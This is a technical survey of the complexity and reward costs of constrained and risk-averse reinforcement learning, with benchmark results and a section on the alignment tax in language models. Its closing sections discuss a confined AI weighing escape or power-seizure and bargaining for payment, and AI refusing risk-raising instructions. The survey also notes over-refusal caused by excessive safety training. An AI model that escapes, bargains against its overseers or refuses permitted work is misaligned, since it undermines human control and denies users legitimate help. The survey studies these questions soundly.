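$$\frac{(1-\gamma\alpha)\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\alpha\,\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{(lower)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\alpha^2\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{(upper)}.$$

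These are about 190 and 4,000 times the risk-neutral number at $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. When $\alpha \ge \gamma$, the upper bound drops to the risk-neutral one.

Learning without the simulator can take far more samples. Deng and colleagues also list bounds for learning in episodes, where the learner has to reach states through its own actions. These bounds grow exponentially with the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, because the rare states that determine nested CVaR may be many unlikely steps away. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and an effective horizon of 10, even the lower bound contains a factor of $20^9$, or about 500 billion.

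If $\alpha$ is smaller than every positive transition probability, nested CVaR becomes the worst possible total. Deng and colleagues then prove matching upper and lower bounds of $|S||A|/p_{\min}$ samples, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability. The bounds don't depend on $\varepsilon$ because the learner only needs to learn which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. With 30 state-action pairs and $p_{\min} = 0.001$, this is about 30,000 samples, far fewer than for a moderately small $\alpha$.

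Chávez and Li give an upper bound for static risk measures, including static CVaR. Over $T$ steps with costs between 0 and 1, the learner needs about

$$\frac{|S||A|\,T^4L^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. They assume that the risk measure is the minimum of $\mathbb{E}[f_\theta(C)]$ over a bounded range of parameters $\theta$, and that $f_\theta$ changes by at most $L$ when the total cost changes by 1. For the expected total, $L = 1$ and the bound is the best possible. For CVaR, $L = 1/\alpha$, so the bound grows by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$, which is 400 at $\alpha = 0.05$. This general bound may be too pessimistic for CVaR, given that a factor of $1/\alpha$ is enough to evaluate a fixed policy from complete runs.

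The state count in the bound includes only the original states, although the optimal policy also depends on the running total. The learner already knows how each action changes the total, so it can reuse the same samples for every value of the total. The larger state space makes planning slower but increases the number of samples needed by only a logarithmic factor.

Chávez and Li also show that some risk measures are statistically intractable. Suppose an opponent may move 5% of the probability to any possible outcome. The risk then depends on the worst outcome, even if it happens only once in a trillion runs, and no realistic number of samples can rule out such an outcome. CVaR avoids this problem because its opponent can multiply each probability by at most $1/\alpha$.

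### Samples for chance constraints

Under a chance constraint, there can be exponentially many candidate policies, so instead of testing each one, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* estimates the transition probabilities once, with an error margin for each state and action. A backward recursion over states and remaining budgets then computes the highest violation probability consistent with these margins. If the margins contain the true probabilities, this is a valid upper bound for every policy at once, including one that the learner picks after seeing the data.

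The number of samples is about

$$\frac{|S||A|}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\rho^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

with a matching lower bound up to logarithms. Here $\rho$ is a safety margin on the probability of a violation. The final policy satisfies the original chance constraint, but its reward is only close to that of the best policy whose violation probability, after rounding, is at most $\delta - \rho$. Besides a solver for the planning problem, the result assumes that each action has at most a constant number of possible next states.

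In the running example, a margin of $\rho = 0.01$ adds 3 million samples to the 3 million needed for the reward. Strict feasibility for expected costs instead multiplies the number of samples needed for the reward. This difference doesn't mean that chance constraints are easier to learn, because the benchmark here excludes policies close to the limit, while Vaswani and colleagues compare their policy with the best one that meets the full budget.

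The bound is much less useful for rare disasters. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$, $\rho$ can be at most $10^{-6}$, and the margin alone accounts for at least $10^{13}$ samples per state-action pair. Testing one fixed policy takes far less data, since 3 million independent runs without a violation show with 95% confidence that its violation probability is below about $10^{-6}$. The lower bound concerns the worst case over all values of $\delta$, so it doesn't rule out a more efficient learner when $\delta$ is tiny.

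### What gradient-based methods guarantee

Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm is primal-dual, meaning it alternates between planning in the estimated model and adjusting the multiplier on cost. In the running example, their bound on the number of rounds under relaxed feasibility is about 100 million, even ignoring constant factors. Solving one linear program on the estimated model would take much less computation, but their guarantee for this approach requires $|S|$ times as many samples.

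The algorithm and its version for linear CMDPs both return a random mixture of the policies from all rounds, so their guarantees do not cover the last policy on its own.

Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the last policy itself converges to the optimum. Their method adjusts the policy's parameters in small steps along an estimated gradient. To keep the multiplier $\lambda$ from oscillating, it subtracts a penalty $\tfrac{\omega}{2}\lambda^2$. With the best multiplier for each policy, this amounts to penalizing the overrun by $\tfrac{1}{2\omega}\max(0, \mathbb{E}[C]-B)^2$. As with the earlier quadratic penalty, the optimum of the modified problem can slightly exceed the budget. Its expected cost in the one-state example is $4 + 2\omega$, so the designer must make $\omega$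 small or lower the budget.

The method can also produce a deterministic policy. It adds random noise to the actions or the policy's parameters during training for exploration, and switches the noise off afterwards. Montenegro and colleagues give conditions under which the resulting policy converges to the best deterministic one. They cite an earlier method that learns deterministic policies under a single constraint and needs a number of samples proportional to $\varepsilon^{-18}$. The new method allows several constraints and continuous states and actions.

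The main assumption is gradient domination, which roughly means that a policy with a small gradient must be close to optimal. This rules out poor local optima, so the result doesn't contradict the fact that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard in general. The approach best suits continuous actions such as steering angles. If the only choices were a safe action and a risky one, switching off the randomness would turn a policy that takes the risky action 40% of the time into one that always or never takes it.

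Gradient domination fails for nested risk measures such as nested CVaR, according to a 2021 proof that Deng and colleagues cite, so gradient methods may converge to a poor policy for these measures. For chance constraints, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* gives a gradient method that needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples to approximately satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum. Satisfying these conditions doesn't guarantee a near-optimal policy, but the method uses independent data to test every policy it accepts, so safety doesn't depend on how well the optimization worked.

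### Violations while the learner is still learning

The guarantees so far concern only the final policy. Violations during training do no harm in a simulator, but a learner acting in the real world may cause damage before it finds a safe policy. If the average overrun across $N$ runs shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, the total overrun can still grow as $\sqrt N$. For example, an average overrun of 0.001 over a million runs adds up to 1,000.

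In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang study learning without a simulator, both when small constraint violations are allowed and when none are. Their algorithm estimates a model and adjusts a penalty on cost. It balances regret, the total reward lost while learning, against a bound on violations. They say earlier methods often either violate constraints significantly or need many samples.

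A learner that knows nothing about costs cannot rule out violations during training, since the first action it tries may exceed the limit. If it knows a safe policy, that policy's slack determines how fast it can explore. In the one-state example, suppose the learner knows that the safe action costs nothing but doesn't know the cost of the other action. Always taking the other action could cost up to 10 per run. With a budget of 4, the learner can do this in 40% of runs while keeping the expected cost within the limit, but with a budget of 0.1 it can do so in only 1% of runs. A single exploratory run may still cost 10, so such exploration is acceptable only if the limit applies to the average cost rather than to each run.

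## Whether the extra difficulty makes constrained and risk-averse AI agents uncompetitive

An agent that keeps to a budget or avoids risk can earn less than a risk-neutral rival for three reasons: the constraint rules out policies that earn more, finding a good policy takes more computation, and learning one takes more data. Only the last two concern complexity. In the one-state example, a limit of 4 on expected cost lowers the best reward from 30 to 18. A tiny linear program finds the new optimum, so the whole loss of 12 comes from the constraint itself. A faster computer would not recover it, and an operator who sets the limit has judged that the limit is worth the loss. If a learning agent under the same limit earned only 14, the further loss of 4 would come from too little computation or data, and better training could recover it.

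### The case that careful agents lose

A risk-neutral planner can maximize expected reward in polynomial time. For a constrained or risk-averse planner, the problem is NP-hard if no run may exceed a budget, and PSPACE-hard if the planner must limit the probability of a bad total. Such a planner has to keep track of what it has already spent, whereas a risk-neutral planner needs only the current state and perhaps the time step. It also has to learn about rare outcomes, and estimating the average of the worst 1% of runs can take about 100 times as many runs as estimating the mean.

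If P ≠ NP, better software cannot remove this extra difficulty. As problems grow, a constrained or risk-averse agent must spend more and more time computing or accept worse plans, in addition to the reward it deliberately gives up. Customers can see that an agent is slow or overly cautious without seeing the accidents it avoided. Under enough competitive pressure, developers would loosen the constraints or lose their customers.

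### Replies, and where they fail

This argument compares the easiest version of an unconstrained agent's planning problem with the hardest version of a constrained or risk-averse agent's. Planning under limits on expected cost still takes only polynomial time if the policy may randomize. This includes a limit on the probability of a single catastrophic event, however low the limit, so the argument's claim about computational difficulty fails for such events. The claim still applies when the danger comes from a total that builds up over many steps, or when the policy must be deterministic.

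Many hardness proofs also apply only when the problem contains numbers with many digits or the exact optimum is required. In the MDP with 10 states and 20 steps, planning for a nearly optimal CVaR took about 12 million multiplications, compared with 6,000 for expected reward. This factor of 2,000 grows only polynomially, and an ordinary computer does 12 million multiplications in a fraction of a second. Rounding helps less when a deterministic policy must meet limits on several very rare catastrophes, because the rounding then has to be extremely fine.

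The extra memory is often a single running total. Storing a table with a row for every possible total is a burden for a conventional planner, but keeping track of the total is much less of a burden for a language model that already reads the whole record of what it has done.

Schmalz and Trevizan's experiments only partly support the possibility that hard instances are also rare. Each method solved some problems quickly, but none did well on all of them. The easiest instances tended to be those where the best unconstrained policy already met the limits. The constraints don't change the best policy in those cases, so they are poor evidence that useful constraints add little computation.

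In large environments, the risk-neutral agent doesn't solve its planning problem exactly either. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe a situation, which makes even an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states too slow to use. If the agent sees only noisy observations of the state, planning over a horizon of polynomial length is PSPACE-complete with or without limits on expected cost. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AI systems to be risk-averse, acknowledges that maximizing expected utility is intractable in general, so real systems can only approximate it. When both agents rely on heuristics, their competitiveness depends on how much each achieves with the same computation and data. Worst-case complexity doesn't determine this, so it has to be measured in experiments.

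### Reward lost on robot and game benchmarks

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven cost-sensitive learning methods with PPO, a standard algorithm that here ignores costs, on eight simulated robot tasks at three difficulty levels. Each method had 500 million training steps and ten repetitions. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25. The table compares PPO with the highest-reward safe method on selected tasks.

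| Task and level | PPO: reward | PPO: cost | Best safe method: reward | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block past hazards, 1 | 64.5 | 228 | 64.3 | 24.4 |
| Moving to goals past hazards, 1 | 36.6 | 100 | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| The same, 2 | 30.0 | 97 | 73.3 | 24.6 |
| Reaching with an arm, 1 | 205.9 | 85 | 176.6 | 6.2 |
| Humanoid walking under a speed limit, 1 | 5,376 | 1,153 | 2,443 | 12.0 |
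| Six-legged walking with four feet off the ground, 3 | 15.6 | 136 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The constrained agents lose anywhere from almost none to almost all of the reward. Much of the humanoid's loss is probably reward that the constraint rules out, since the task rewards moving forward and the constraint limits speed. For the six-legged robot, it is unclear whether no good gait exists on two feet or the methods failed to find one.

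The second goal task is the most informative, because a constrained method earned more than twice as much reward as PPO. The best unconstrained policy earns at least as much as any constrained one, so PPO must have missed at least 59% of the attainable reward. This is direct evidence that the risk-neutral agent also depends on imperfect heuristics, and that their errors can reduce reward by more than the constraint does.

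Tuning can also affect reward more than the constraint does. On the block-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues changed one setting that limits how far each update can move the policy. The reward of three constrained methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, while the cost stayed near 25. Untuned PPO earned less than that, but they did not tune PPO in the same way, so the comparison doesn't show how much the constraint reduces reward when both agents are well tuned.

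They also varied the cost limit for PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a multiplier on cost during training. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. When policies may randomize, the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limit, so even a perfect planner would lose at least as much reward from the cut as it would gain from the increase. The asymmetry alone is therefore not evidence of computational difficulty.

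*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) makes a similar comparison on tasks built from the video game Doom, where agents see only images. In one task, the agent collects health items and must avoid poison. At the hardest level, PPO earned 53.2 after 500 million steps. A constrained agent trained directly on that level for 300 million steps earned 6.7. When the same 300 million steps were spread over the three levels, from easy to hard, it earned 18.8 and kept its average cost just under 5. So at least 12 of the 47 points between the directly trained agent and PPO were due to a failure of learning. The rest could be reward that the constraint rules out or further failure of learning.

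In another of the Doom tasks, agents carry weapons to a delivery zone. Carrying too much counts against the constraint and also slows them down, so the constraint encourages behaviour that also earns more reward. At the hardest level, a constrained method earned a reward of 2.8, compared with 2.0 for PPO.

A low cost can also mean that the agent does very little. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) studies image-based warnings for driving agents. In 1,000 test episodes on a simulated racetrack, no agent completed even one stage of the route. Across the methods, average cost had a correlation of 0.98 with distance travelled, so the agents with lower costs had mostly moved less.

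None of these experiments separates the reward that the constraint rules out from the other losses. Researchers could measure it on MDPs small enough to solve exactly with the occupancy linear program, by comparing the optimum with and without the constraint. Any further shortfall of a learning agent would come from limited computation or data.

### Training time

The usual Lagrangian method adds little work, since it needs only a multiplier and a second network that predicts costs. In one of the racetrack runs of *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, simulation took 18.2 of the 19.2 hours of training. The remaining hour included updates that an unconstrained agent would also need, so dropping the constraint would save at most about 5% of the training time. In a faster simulator, simulation took only 0.7 of 1.7 hours, so the same reasoning shows only that the saving would be at most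 about 59%.

More elaborate methods vary widely in how much computing time they add. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 1.5% more GPU time than PPO-Lagrangian for a more complex multiplier rule. *SHAPO* (2026) adds a further policy update for safer exploration, which raises the running time from 85 to 100 minutes. A method in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) takes almost three times as long to train as a simpler Lagrangian one. In *LOCU* (2026), most methods slowed down when the number of constraints rose to nine.

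Some slowdowns have causes other than the constraint. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) found that a Lagrangian method that reuses old data took roughly twice as long as constrained methods that use only fresh data, but Tomilin and colleagues measured a threefold difference of the same kind between two unconstrained algorithms.

Recognizing danger can take more computing time than avoiding it. On the racetrack, training took 20 to 22% longer when the driving agents used an image model to score every frame. In the faster simulator, which otherwise didn't need to draw images, training took about 4.5 times as long even though the model scored only every fourth frame.

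All these overheads are relative to agents that already have a constraint. Timing constrained and unconstrained training on the same task, with equal tuning, would be more useful.

### The alignment tax on language models

For language models, the corresponding quantity is the alignment tax, the capability a model loses in safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of this tax to 2021 work by Askell and others. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, which again combines forbidden reward with the side effects of training.

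*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model, which others had trained to reason at length, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. One version of the data paired each question with a short fixed thought and a refusal, and the other used long reasoning. The paper measured accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

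| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then fine-tuned on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then fine-tuned on long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The fine-tuning took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs, so computation was not the problem. Little of the loss can be forbidden reward either, because a rule against harmful answers doesn't forbid solving a mathematics problem. The more likely cause is that narrow training data disrupted abilities unrelated to safety. Results for another model in the paper support this explanation. After fine-tuning on the long reasoning data, its accuracy on the science test fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, but its safety did not improve, as its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

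If the alignment tax is mostly a side effect, better training should reduce it. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that removes the part of each safety update that would interfere with general tasks. It reports no loss of accuracy on mathematics, code or instruction following when training on 40% of a public safety dataset. *SAVeR²* (2026) tries to reduce the tax by choosing training examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding answers that a program can verify. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that small amounts of safety data barely lower scores on standard tests, but that excessive safety training makes models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These refusals stem from the training data, since the model hasn't learned to tell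 the two apart.

Fine-tuning on refusals is not constrained planning in the sense of a CMDP. Safe RLHF is much closer to it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses $y$ to prompts $x$ that score well on a learned reward $r$. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, Safe RLHF adds a learned measure of harmfulness $c$ and solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

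with an adjustable multiplier. This is a limit on expected cost, the kind that linear programming handles.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), ordinary PPO reached a reward of 2.78, Safe RLHF 4.05 and the paper's own constrained method 4.22. Both constrained methods also had lower harm scores. The paper's explanation is that helpful answers tend to be harmless too, whereas speed and collision avoidance conflict in robot tasks. This explains why the constraint rules out little reward, but not why the constrained methods earned more. As in the second goal task, PPO must have stopped short of its optimum. The measured difference in reward therefore reflects the training methods more than the constraint.

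Training can also target stronger requirements than an average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then tests whether the finished model meets the real limit with high confidence. It reports that this made three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters more helpful and more harmless than earlier methods did.

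*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) maximizes CVaR instead of the mean. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the objective as the average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses to each prompt. At $\alpha = 0.05$, only one sampled response in twenty falls in that fraction, so training needs more samples. The model generates the samples itself and a learned reward scores them, so getting more of them mostly takes more computation.

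### Very rare catastrophes

Most of these experiments limit an expected cost, the constraint for which the complexity argument was weakest. The limits are also loose. In one driving task of *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, episodes last 500 steps, each step in contact with a hazard adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is 25, so an agent may touch hazards in 5% of its steps. *SGPC* (2026) tests limits as low as 5 per episode, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) aims for almost-sure safety by setting the tolerance to zero. Even zero violations in a few hundred test episodes would be little evidence that the risk is as low as one in a million.

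Testing one fixed policy for such a risk takes about 3 million runs. In a simulator running a million steps per second, a speed Tomilin and colleagues reached on two tasks, 3 million runs of 1,000 steps each take 50 minutes. A single physical robot would need almost six years at one minute per run. Every retrained policy would need a new test. The simulator is much faster than the robot, but it only covers the disasters that its designers included.

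The need to estimate the probability of rare catastrophes is only partly a disadvantage of careful agents. Suppose a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in each run and would destroy a billion units of value. Its expected loss is 1,000 units per run, so a risk-neutral agent that counts the loss also has to estimate the probability. A risk-neutral rival avoids this work only if its reward leaves the catastrophe out. Developers may be strongly tempted to leave it out, because an agent that makes 1,000 runs with this risk has a 99.9% chance of never causing the catastrophe.

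### Proposals for risk-averse agents, and doubts about adoption

Anna Salamon presented an early version of the idea, mostly Carl Shulman's work, in a talk titled *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*. It starts from a confined AI that weighs whether to attempt an escape. Forethought develops the idea in detail. An AI with unintended goals and a 50% chance of seizing power would, if risk-neutral, demand more than half of all resources to cooperate. Forethought therefore recommends training AI systems toward the utility function

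$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

for wealth $w$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ per dollar, the AI prefers a 51% chance of \$394 to a 50% chance of unlimited wealth. Spread over time, that payment comes to about 10 cents a day.

Maximizing expected exponential utility is the same as maximizing the entropic risk measure of wealth. Forethought favours this utility function partly because the AI's choices don't depend on what it already owns or on independent risks elsewhere. For the same reason, a planner can ignore past rewards and work backward with little more computation than a risk-neutral planner needs. The argument that computational complexity makes risk-averse agents uncompetitive is therefore weakest for this form of risk aversion.

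Forbidden reward is the more serious concern. To address it, Forethought proposes separating the AI's own wealth from its employer's. Hedge funds pay risk-averse traders in ways that lead them to make nearly risk-neutral decisions with the fund's money, and a developer could pay an AI similarly. How well this works depends on how well the developer can judge the AI's output. Critics object that safety research is especially valuable and especially hard to judge. Forethought suggests paying later, auditing samples, or having another AI criticize the results, all of which take time and labour.

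Such an AI may also refuse instructions that raise the risk of what it regards as a catastrophe. Forethought estimates that an AI would accept a roughly tenfold increase in that risk if it were at least 90% sure it could still use its payment after a catastrophe. To accept a thousandfold increase, it would have to be more than 99.9% sure. If the risk was tiny to begin with, a thousandfold increase may still be well worth accepting, and a risk-neutral rival would accept it.

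Training may also fail to produce the intended preferences. Developers can reward cautious choices only in small gambles and must hope that the caution carries over to enormous ones. Forethought reports that the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly in its first experiments with language models.

Caution can help an agent compete when it bears its own losses. This complicates the argument that developers are unlikely to adopt careful agents because competition rewards whatever gains resources fastest. Suppose agents repeatedly bet on a fair coin that triples the stake or loses it. A risk-neutral agent stakes everything, because each round multiplies its expected wealth by 1.5, and after ten rounds 99.9% of such agents are broke. An agent that always stakes a quarter of its wealth has 1.8 times its original wealth after five wins and five losses. Forethought's AIs would be far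 more cautious than that once they had any wealth, and would hardly grow rich. Forethought counts this as an advantage, since it keeps them from gradually taking over the economy.

The doubters have a stronger case when the losses fall on others. If outsiders bear the harm from a catastrophe, neither bankruptcy nor dissatisfied customers will remove the reckless agent in time, and its developer keeps the extra reward until the agent is removed. This problem would remain even if every constrained or risk-sensitive planning problem had a fast algorithm.

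When users bear the losses themselves, demand may favour caution. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* predicts that an agent's attitude to risk will affect users' satisfaction and trust. The benchmarks measure reward and cost rather than customer demand, so testing this prediction would require data on how often users choose, keep or switch off agents that differ only in their caution.
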